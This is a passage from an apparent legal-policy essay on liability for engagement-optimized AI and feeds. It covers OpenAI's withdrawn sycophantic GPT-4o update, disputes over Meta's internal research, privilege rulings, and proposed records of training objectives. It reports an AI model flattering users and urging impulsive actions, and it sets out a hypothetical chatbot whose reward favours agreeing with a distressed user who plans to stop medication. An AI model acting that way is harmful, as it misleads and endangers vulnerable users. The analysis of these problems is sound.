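Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI said the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

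One of the changes was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison between versions with and without the new reward. The explanation fits the earlier experiment well, but OpenAI's account alone doesn't prove the ratings were the decisive change.

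The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, a risk in GPT-4o that OpenAI staff had been discussing for some time. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and chose to launch.

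The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure reached a very large number of people.

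This record supports a finding of negligence better than one of knowledge. OpenAI had identified the general risk, was adding a reward that could make it worse, and had no release test for it. Recklessness would depend on what the people who approved the launch understood. They may not have been aware of any serious danger if they took the testers' remarks as a complaint about tone, but they would be much closer to conscious disregard if someone had told them that the model was encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI acted quickly once the problem was clear, so it is hard to argue that it knowingly let the problem continue.

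A sycophancy test might have missed the targeted behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment, but it would probably have had a better chance of catching OpenAI's update, which flattered people generally. OpenAI later said it was adding such a test. Its account describes bad behaviour but no injuries. The update can't explain the death in *Raine*, because Adam Raine died before it came out.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. People who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Optimizing for engagement could exploit this preference for answers that serve users badly. The experiments measured intentions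 after short interactions, so they don't establish lasting damage.

Evidence on companionship is less clear. In March 2025, a month before the update, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used it, so the trial didn't prove that ChatGPT was making its heaviest users lonely. Loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial still gave OpenAI a reason to look more closely at these users.

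### How hindsight changes the picture

OpenAI itself wrote that the testers' doubts were "hinting at something important". Those doubts look more important now that the outcome is known. This is an example of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened.

Hindsight bias can decide a case. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those judging in advance thought the risk justified the cost. Another group learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and more than half of them found the city negligent. Jurors in an engagement case resemble the second group, because they know a teenager was harmed before they read the company's internal memo.

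Lawsuits add a further distortion through the choice of documents. Suppose a company makes 1,000 launches, and its staff later turn out to have raised doubts as follows:

| | Doubts raised | No doubts raised |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 200 | 800 |
| Launches that caused serious harm | 8 | 2 |

When a manager read a warning before launch, the chance of serious harm was 4%, because 192 of the 200 launches with warnings went well. That was 16 times the risk of a launch without one, which could easily justify a week of further testing but was too low to conclude that harm was coming. Lawyers investigating the ten harmful launches will find a warning in eight of them, so the warnings will look more reliable than they were.

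To judge a warning fairly, a court needs to know how specific it was and how often similar warnings proved wrong. A tester's remark that a model feels slightly off is like many remarks made about products that turn out fine. The Facebook researchers' report of April 2019 was much more specific because it described what political parties were doing and why. A year later, Zuckerberg also had test results for a possible fix, so he had more evidence than a colleague's hunch.

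Hindsight can also favour the company. Meta can now cite the experiments from the 2020 election as evidence that its ranking didn't polarize people, which may help it show that the ranking did less damage than critics feared. But nobody had run those experiments when Zuckerberg declined to extend the fix in April 2020, so they can't have been his reason for declining.

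## Whether liability for knowledge discourages companies from looking

Much of the case against Facebook's 2018 change relies on what the company's own researchers wrote. If Facebook had never asked them to study the feed, its critics would have had less to cite. A written finding of harm is evidence that a company knew about it, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer without such studies. But a company can't fix a harm it hasn't found, and ignorance may not be a defence in a negligence case.

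Diamantis describes the same conflict in criminal law. The audits that help a company prevent crimes can also give it the knowledge that makes otherwise lawful conduct a crime.

### When it pays not to look

Suppose a company suspects that its feed is making some teenagers ill. A proper study would cost $2 million, and the company thinks it has a 30% chance of finding harm. If the feed is harmful, switching to a safer one would cost the company $20 million in profit. Keeping the current feed would cause $60 million of further harm, which the company would have to pay for if a court held it liable. If the company finds harm and expects to be held liable, it will therefore switch.

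The expected costs to the company are:

| | Liable only if it actually knew | Liable if it should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | $0 | 30% × $60 million = $18 million |
| Investigates and fixes any harm | $2 million + 30% × $20 million = $8 million | $8 million |

The company saves $8 million by not looking if it is liable only for what it actually knew, but saves $10 million by looking if it is also liable for what it should have known. Looking is also better for the company and its users combined, since it costs $8 million and prevents an expected $18 million of harm.

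The company in this example would act on a bad result, and it avoids the study because such a result would oblige it to give up $20 million.

The second column assumes that injured teenagers can win without the study. If they have only a 40% chance of winning without it, not investigating costs $7.2 million, which is again cheaper than the $8 million expected cost of looking. The two costs are equal when the chance is 44%. A study may also help teenagers who fell ill before the company carried it out. If it would let them win another $10 million, the expected cost of looking rises to $11 million, and the break-even chance rises to 61%. So a company can still save money by not looking, even under a rule that gives no credit for ignorance.

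American companies face both rules at once. Something close to the first applies under COPPA and in California claims for punitive damages, and the second applies in negligence claims. Meta's 2020 memo about underage users, which contains the phrase "incentivizes not knowing", fits the first column of the table.

### What two researchers told the Senate

Two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had acted on this kind of incentive. Jason Sattizahn studied user safety there from 2018 to 2024, and Cayce Savage led research on young people in virtual reality. Both said that Meta tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal studies in 2021, and that it assigned each of them a lawyer to review their work.

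*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes a survey in which 47% of women and 23% of men said harm in virtual reality had caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim ignorance of them. Such a plan might not work, because the law can attribute an agent's knowledge to the company that hired it.

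Savage writes in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing in virtual reality. As a result, she couldn't tell senators what percentage of children experienced them. She also says that Meta purposely avoided collecting data that would have revealed how many users were underage.

Meta called the claims "nonsense", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025). It said there had never been a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division on issues including youth safety and well-being. Sattizahn replies in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of those studies. They complained that lawyers decided what researchers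 could ask and report.

Sattizahn says Meta made his team erase findings that children in Germany had received sexual demands in virtual reality. A Meta spokeswoman said privacy law required the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn says the researchers had interviewed a child's mother with her consent and had collected nothing that identified the child. He also says Meta's lawyers edited the results in almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosure. Meta denies that its lawyers edit results.

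The figure of 180 studies is good evidence that Meta didn't stop looking altogether, but it doesn't refute the claim that Meta avoided particular questions. The timing supports the researchers, since the restrictions followed a leak that had made findings damaging to the company. But the leak brought hostile press coverage and congressional hearings as well as legal risk, so we can't tell from the researchers' testimony how much of the change was due to liability. Their testimony is also mostly about virtual reality, not ranked feeds.

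### The study that stopped after a pilot

Documents about a halted Facebook experiment are more relevant to the engagement cases. Six school districts quote them in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in the federal litigation against Meta and other platforms. In late 2019, Meta designed Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, then compare them with people who kept using them. Random selection would let the researchers test whether the apps caused changes in well-being, and an internal document called the project "one of our first causal approaches".

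In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants. Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, asked whether such bias could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were harmful if it didn't publish bad results and they leaked.

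A Meta spokesman said the study stopped because its methodology was flawed and accused the plaintiffs of using "cherry-picked quotes", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The article doesn't mention that the results came from pilot tests, a detail that helps Meta because companies run pilots partly to find problems with a method. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so those who had read that it was bad for them might have expected to feel better. But every experiment of this kind has that problem, and Meta's researchers would have known that when they designed the study.

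Outside academics ran a similar experiment with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election. Hunt Allcott and colleagues report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) that people who left Facebook for six weeks felt 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for only one. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. The pilot was therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, though the effect seems small on average. Meta's cooperation also makes it harder to argue that the company was determined never to learn how its platforms affect users.

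The school districts' brief goes further and accuses Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether Facebook could determine whether greater use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and the company answered "No". The answer looks evasive next to a 2019 internal finding that young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. But the pilot doesn't directly contradict the company's answer, because the brief doesn't say that the pilot produced separate results for teenage girls.

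The cancellation amounts to wilful blindness if Meta wanted to avoid confirming the pilot's results, but not if it honestly thought the method was hopeless. Meta did continue other research, and in 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". One employee objected to the study's acronym, MYST, because it would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked.

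### Lawyers' advice to researchers

The best evidence of why a company cancelled or changed a study may be its lawyers' advice, which is usually secret. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. Under the *crime-fraud exception*, a client loses this protection if it uses the advice to further a crime or fraud.

The District of Columbia is suing Meta under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed what lawyers had told them, then demanded the documents back. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled against Meta on October 23, 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. Two documents described advice to remove material showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators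 could use it. A third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth was about advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already a defendant in the federal litigation. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability" in that case. She treated this as misconduct covered by the exception, which she read as extending beyond crime and fraud. Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams noted in a footnote that whether Meta actually acted on the advice was not before the court. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm,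 judge rules*.

Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. She said Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the communications, as Curley reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

Within ten days, two California courts had reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026) reports the federal ruling, and the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. It found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research,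 how to characterize it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

Meta asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that would have made Williams withdraw her rulings. The court refused on July 16, 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the writ would be justified only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used legal advice to further a fraud. The refusal left the rulings in force but did not establish that they were correct.

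In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the federal litigation made a distinction similar to the Los Angeles court's. He ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed, but kept the lawyers' messages privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice make a strong objection to Williams's reasoning. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to write "this is negligence" in their notes, or to present a guess as the company's conclusion. If advice becomes misconduct whenever it makes liability harder to prove, very little legal advice is safe, and companies will ask for less of it. Telling a researcher to remove an accurate finding is different from correcting a careless phrase, but under the California approach, plaintiffs would get the original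 version.

That approach doesn't work for a study that lawyers persuaded the company not to run, because no original exists to produce. Under the Los Angeles ruling, plaintiffs may comment on the direction of the company's research, but they can't see the legal advice behind that direction. Privilege can therefore hide the evidence that a plaintiff needs to prove wilful blindness.

### What each remedy does to the figures

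A court or legislature could simply choose the rule of "should have known". Where the law requires actual knowledge, as it often does for punishment, six other remedies would change the expected costs as follows:

| Remedy | Cost of not investigating | Cost of investigating |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8 million |
| Wilful blindness counts as knowledge | $0 | $8 million |
| Duty to investigate, with a $40 million fine that a quarter of offenders pay | $10 million | $8 million |
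| Privilege for the company's self-critical analysis | $0 | $2 million |
| Credit for acting on findings | $0 | $8 million |
| Penalties for destroying records | $0 | $8 million |
| Outside researchers who detect half of harmful feeds | $3 million | $8 million |

Only the duty to investigate makes looking the cheaper choice.

**Wilful blindness** has no effect at first because a company that sees a 30% chance of harm doesn't believe that harm is highly probable. Suppose a pilot raises the chance to 80%, and a court would have a 50% chance of recognizing why the company cancelled the full study. Cancelling then has an expected cost of 50% × 80% × $60 million = $24 million, while finishing the study and fixing any harm costs $18 million. The doctrine therefore encourages a company to finish the study after such a pilot, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to run the pilot.

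**A duty to investigate** works only if the regulator enforces it. If the regulator catches a quarter of offenders, the fine must exceed $32 million to deter them. American drug regulators can require manufacturers to study a drug's safety after approving it. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017), Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed about 600 studies that manufacturers had been required or had agreed to do in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, manufacturers had completed only about half of the studies and had not started a fifth of them.

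A company could also satisfy a bare duty to look with a cheap survey designed to find nothing. The European Commission's fine against Temu over a poor risk assessment suggests that a regulator can also police the quality of the work. Requiring researchers to register what they will measure before they begin is another safeguard. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other aspects of medicine also changed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing outcomes that looked good.

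Registration would make it easier to notice when a company drops awkward questions or results. According to the school districts' brief, an internal Meta study estimated that 55% of American Facebook users had mild problematic use and 3.1% had severe. Meta's published research gave 3.1% as an upper bound for problematic use as a whole. If Meta had registered both measures, readers could have asked why the one for mild use was missing.

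**A privilege for self-critical analysis** would keep a company's candid reviews of its own conduct out of court. Some American courts have recognized one, notably for hospital reviews of patient care, but many have refused. In the table, the privilege reduces the cost of looking to $2 million because the company can run the study, ignore the result and still avoid liability. It therefore removes the pressure to fix the feed and keeps the best evidence from the people the feed hurts.

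**Credit for acting on findings** avoids that problem by rewarding only companies that fix the harm. It can't help under a rule of actual knowledge, because a company that stays ignorant already owes nothing. Under a rule of "should have known", it could cancel the $3 million that the study would add to claims over earlier injuries, which would lower the break-even point from 61% back to 44%. But the credit has to be large enough. Diamantis cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's criticism that federal sentencing guidelines offer companies too small a reduction when policing themselves makes the government much more likely to catch them.

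Some evidence from pollution control suggests that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves works best when they also face a threat of enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The study measured only reports, so it doesn't show whether companies looked harder for violations or polluted less.

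**Penalties for destroying records** protect only evidence that already exists. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation already carries up to 20 years in prison. Heavier penalties could discourage the kind of deletion Sattizahn alleges, but they wouldn't cover a question that lawyers removed before anyone answered it. They could also discourage studies, since a company that can't get rid of bad results has more reason to avoid producing them.

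**Access for outside researchers** makes it matter less whether the company chooses to look. In the example, the company still prefers not to look, but outsiders find half of the harmful feeds anyway, and publication gives the company the knowledge it was avoiding. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has allowed researchers approved by national regulators to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. But data alone often can't show what caused an illness, and researchers who want to test a different feed in a phone app still need the company's cooperation.

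## What a record of a training objective should contain

A *record of a training objective* is a dated document in which a company states what it optimizes a system for, why, what harms it foresaw, what it measured and who approved the system. Knowing which metrics a company trained its software to increase would help outside researchers, judges and often the company's own managers learn more from the platform's data. European law already requires some developers to document part of this, but the rules mostly don't cover companies that run feeds.

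### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act has two lists of what technical documentation must contain. The longer one, in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much each parameter matters. The shorter one, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, covers general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots. It also includes "what the model is designed to optimise for", but only "as applicable".

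Under Annex IV the provider must also justify its performance metrics, list "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and risks to health, and include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Such a file would be very useful to a teenager suing over a feed, but a feed is not normally a high-risk system. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the largest platforms' recommender systems to the high-risk list, but legislators dropped the proposal from the final text. A ranker that only predicts clicks and comments isn't a general-purpose model either, so neither annex covers the weight Facebook gives to comments. The shorter annex does cover the model behind ChatGPT.

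Neither file is public. The provider of a high-risk system must keep its file available to national regulators for ten years. The provider of a general-purpose model must give its file on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Legislators changed some of the dates in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers keep up to date, gives the dates now in force:

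| Documentation | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Annex XI) | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit (Annex IV) | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products (Annex IV) | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory, but both must still obey the Act. Signatories fill in a form and keep old versions of it until ten years after the model reaches the market, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

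The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the training process, including what the developer optimized for, and 200 words on how and why the developer made its main choices. Regulators may request these answers, but businesses that build products on the model do not receive them. The form's sample answer describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on "a dataset of human preferences" to become more useful. That answer omits whose preferences were used, so a company could give it whether they came from doctors checking medical advice or from lonely users rewarding flattery.

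Article 27 of the Digital Services Act does apply to feeds, and it requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters" (reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that the platform doesn't have to describe every parameter. The company with the two-post ranker could write that it favours posts likely to start a conversation because users value discussion. A user couldn't tell from this whether the company had set the comment weight at 1.1, which puts the calm post first, or at 5, which puts the insulting one first. The Commission can learn more, because Article 40 lets it require the largest platforms to explain how they design and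 test their recommender systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new model that describes its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Neither law requires a developer to disclose what it optimizes its models for. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, those deaths would fall outside California's definition because they did not occur in a single incident.

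### What companies publish voluntarily

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019, and it is now the short document that usually accompanies a model. It describes the model's intended uses and limits and gives test results, ideally for different groups of people. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a series of model cards would leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds.

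One proposal to fill this gap is the *reward report*, in which a company describes the reward, how it scaled the reward's terms against each other, and any other measure it used to tune the system. The company also lists "oversight metrics", which it watches but doesn't optimize, and explains why it leaves them out of the reward. The report ends with a changelog and a list of events that would make the company revisit it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends the same form for systems that developers retrain on data from users, even if nobody calls the process reinforcement learning, so the recommendation covers ranked feeds.

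Gilbert and colleagues tried the form on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. They worked from Meta's published documents and corresponded with its designers. The exercise raised questions about which metrics Meta used (conversation length, for example), which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto the chatbot's operation. The answers would matter in a lawsuit. But a company can complete the form without naming the individual who approved the system, and the events listed in the form require the company only to revisit the document, not to commit to changing the system.

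OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave but contains no reward formula. By February 2025 it included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Two months later, after adding a reward based on users' ratings, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Someone who relied on the Model Spec alone would have expected the opposite behaviour. The "model spec" required by the Code of Practice has the same limitation. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the research group GovAI, signatories must describe the principles they want a model to follow, how it should rank them, what it should refuse and its standing instructions. They could do all this without mentioning a reward for return visits.

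Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, is a harder case because Anthropic also uses it in training. In the method Anthropic described in 2022, a model judges which of two answers better follows written principles, and engineers train a reward model on those judgments, so the principles help determine the reward. But readers can't tell from the constitution how much Anthropic weights the principles against other rewards, or what results it requires before a release. Anthropic tells Claude in the constitution not to optimize for engagement, but that doesn't show that nobody at the company rewarded Claude for doing so.

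X has published much more of its objective. Its January 2026 release showed that the feed adds up weighted predictions, but it omitted the weights, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X added them on August 13. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting the post.

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers corrected them the next day, because the weights apply to predicted probabilities and not to actual likes and reports. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the two terms are

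0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and −234 × 0.00002 = −0.0047,

so the risk of a report cancels less than half of what the expected like adds. A record needs typical probabilities as well as weights, or readers will make the same mistake.

X's code also doesn't show why X chose these numbers, what harms its staff foresaw or what results a new version must achieve before release. In 2023 Twitter removed from its public release the code that counted how often the feed showed tweets from particular groups of users. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, discusses how such statistics could affect which safety features the company ships. A company can optimize for a number that never appears in the ranking formula by releasing only the versions that raise it.

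| Document | Who can read it | Shows the quantity optimized? | Shows the behaviour hoped for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV file | Regulators | Yes | Yes |
| Annex XI file | Regulators, on request | Yes, in general terms | Mainly intended uses |
| Article 27 explanation | Anyone | Main criteria, usually without weights | No |
| SB 53 report | Anyone | No | Intended uses |
| Model card | Usually anyone | Not normally | Intended uses |
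| Reward report | Up to the company | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Anyone | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anyone | In part | Yes |
| X's August 2026 code | Anyone | The ranking score, without the release criteria | No |

### Seven entries

None of these documents would answer every question courts have asked about engagement systems. A record designed to do so needs seven entries.

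1. **The objective and its weights**, including the numbers that decide which version the company releases. Without these, nobody can test whether a harm helped the winning version to win.
2. **The reason for the proxy.** A company that counts return visits because it takes them as a sign of usefulness has a different aim from one that counts them because its users can't stop.
3. **The harms that staff foresaw**, with an estimate of how likely and how serious each was. A 30% chance may support recklessness, while knowledge requires near certainty.
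4. **The alternatives that the company rejected, and why.** A risk is much harder to justify when a safer version would have kept most of the benefit.
5. **The measured effects, by group.** An average can hide severe harm to a small number of users.
6. **The threshold for changing course.** This is a result, fixed in advance, that would make the company withdraw or alter the system.
7. **The person who decided**, and what she had read. A court needs a person whose awareness it can attribute to the company, and for punitive damages in California that person must be senior.

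Annex IV covers much of this list. But it requires a provider to record trade-offs only where they concern compliance with the Act's technical requirements, so a company might leave out a choice between return visits and users' sleep. The annex also doesn't require a threshold for withdrawal.

### A chatbot trained on ratings and return visits

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, and its growth team wants to reward return visits too. The engineers build three versions:

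- Version A: reward = P(thumbs-up)
- Version B: reward = P(thumbs-up) + 0.5 × P(return)
- Version C: reward = P(thumbs-up) + 0.5 × P(return) − 2 × P(danger)

"Return" means the user comes back within seven days. "Danger" means a trained reviewer would judge the answer to encourage a dangerous plan.

A user in distress writes that he is going to stop taking his medication. The chatbot could agree or object:

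| Answer | P(thumbs-up) | P(return) | P(danger) | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Objects | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Rewarding return visits pushes the chatbot towards agreement, and the penalty for dangerous advice pushes it away. If the penalty's weight were below about 0.10, agreement would still earn the higher reward, but the company could truthfully say that it penalizes dangerous advice. The first entry should therefore contain numbers as well as a description.

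The company then tries each version on a random sample of users, 1% of whom are in distress:

| Version | Thumbs-up | Returned within 7 days | Dangerous encouragement, all users | Dangerous encouragement, users in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 0.5% | 2% |
| B | 71% | 53% | 0.6% | 12% |
| C | 70% | 52% | 0.5% | 3% |

Version B wins on both of the measures that the growth team cares about. Its average rate of dangerous encouragement is barely higher than version A's, although the rate for users in distress is six times as high. The company chooses version C and writes this record:

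| Entry | What the company wrote | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Version C's formula, as above. We release a version only if it also raises return visits. | Purpose |
| Reason for the proxy | Ratings and return visits are our only daily signs that people find the answers useful. Some people may return because they are lonely. | Purpose |
| Foreseen harms | Encouraging dangerous plans, mainly among users in distress. The safety lead sees a 30% chance of more than 100 serious injuries a year. The product team puts it at 5%. | Knowledge, recklessness |
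| Alternatives rejected | A: slightly safer in our test, but return visits are two points lower. B: return visits are one point higher, but dangerous encouragement is four times as common among users in distress. | Recklessness |
| Measured effects | Dangerous encouragement in 12 of 400 conversations with users in distress and 2 of 400 with others. We have not tested users under 18 separately. | Knowledge, recklessness |
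| Threshold | Each week we review 400 conversations with users in distress. If more than 20 contain dangerous encouragement, we go back to version A within 48 hours. | Recklessness |
| Decision | Joan Pell, head of product, approved version C on May 4, 2026, after reading this record. The safety lead's objection is attached. | Attribution |

### What a court could do with the record

The record helps the company on the question of purpose. A plaintiff might allege that the company profits when version C encourages people in distress. But these people are only 1% of users, so even if all of them returned under version C and none under version A, they would account for at most one of the two extra points in return visits. Version C would still have won without them, which makes their injuries look like a side effect rather than a means. The record doesn't settle whether the other point came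 from flattering everyone else, and a plaintiff's lawyers would want that measured too.

The third entry makes it hard to argue that Pell had knowledge, meaning that she was practically certain of injuries when she approved the release, since even the pessimist put the chance at 30%. But the entry also supports a finding of recklessness, because she had read that estimate and turned down a version that looked safer in order to gain return visits. She could answer that the test didn't show version A to be safer, because the difference between 8 and 12 conversations out of 400 could easily be chance. She has no such answer about users under 18. If a 15-year-old is hurt, the company's record shows that it released the chatbot without checking how it treated people his age. That is good evidence of negligence, and of more serious fault if Pell suspected that a test would find problems.

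The threshold matters most after release. Suppose that in the sixth week reviewers find dangerous encouragement in 32 of the 400 conversations. If Pell goes back to version A that day, the record is strong evidence that she responded reasonably to a known risk. If she raises the threshold to 40 and carries on, the changelog will show that she moved the limit after seeing the result, which is some of the best evidence of conscious disregard a plaintiff could have. It still wouldn't prove that she knew injuries were practically certain, because encouraging a dangerous plan doesn't always lead to injury.

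A threshold works only if the sample is large enough. If the true rate stays at 3%, a weekly review of 400 conversations will exceed the 5% threshold by chance in about one week out of 100, while a review of 50 will exceed it in about 19. If the true rate is 8%, the larger review will miss the problem in about one week out of 100, and the smaller one in about 23. A company that wanted its threshold to have little effect could choose a tiny sample and blame each bad week on chance.

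The last entry deals with the problem of scattered facts. At the company with three teams, a record with these seven entries would have put the weight, the test results and the survey on one page, in front of a manager with the power to act. Her signature would be evidence that she was aware of the risk, though she could still testify that she signed without reading. Whether she counted as a managing agent in California would depend on her authority over company policy, so a company might protect itself by having a junior employee sign. A regulator could prevent that by specifying how senior the signatory must be.

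### When the system departs from its record

Software can learn something other than what its developers wrote down, as the game-playing program did when it ran past the coin. In the chatbot example, the penalty depends on a model's prediction of what a reviewer would call dangerous. If that model was trained on few conversations about medication, the chatbot may encourage people to stop taking their medication even though the written formula penalizes this. An accurate record of the objective would then mislead a court about the system's behaviour. The fifth entry is the main protection against this because it records what reviewers saw the chatbot do.

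Gilbert and colleagues describe another gap, *exogenous feedback*, in which the world outside the system changes in response to it. The Polish party that wrote angrier posts to suit Facebook's ranking is an example. No entry about the formula would have revealed this. A company can reduce the gap by recording who might change their behaviour to suit the system and later asking those people whether they did.

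The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms often adjust their ranking weights, and that Twitter updated its published file once soon after releasing it in 2023. A record is therefore useful only if it has a version number and a date and is kept with earlier versions, so that a court can find the one in force when a person was hurt.

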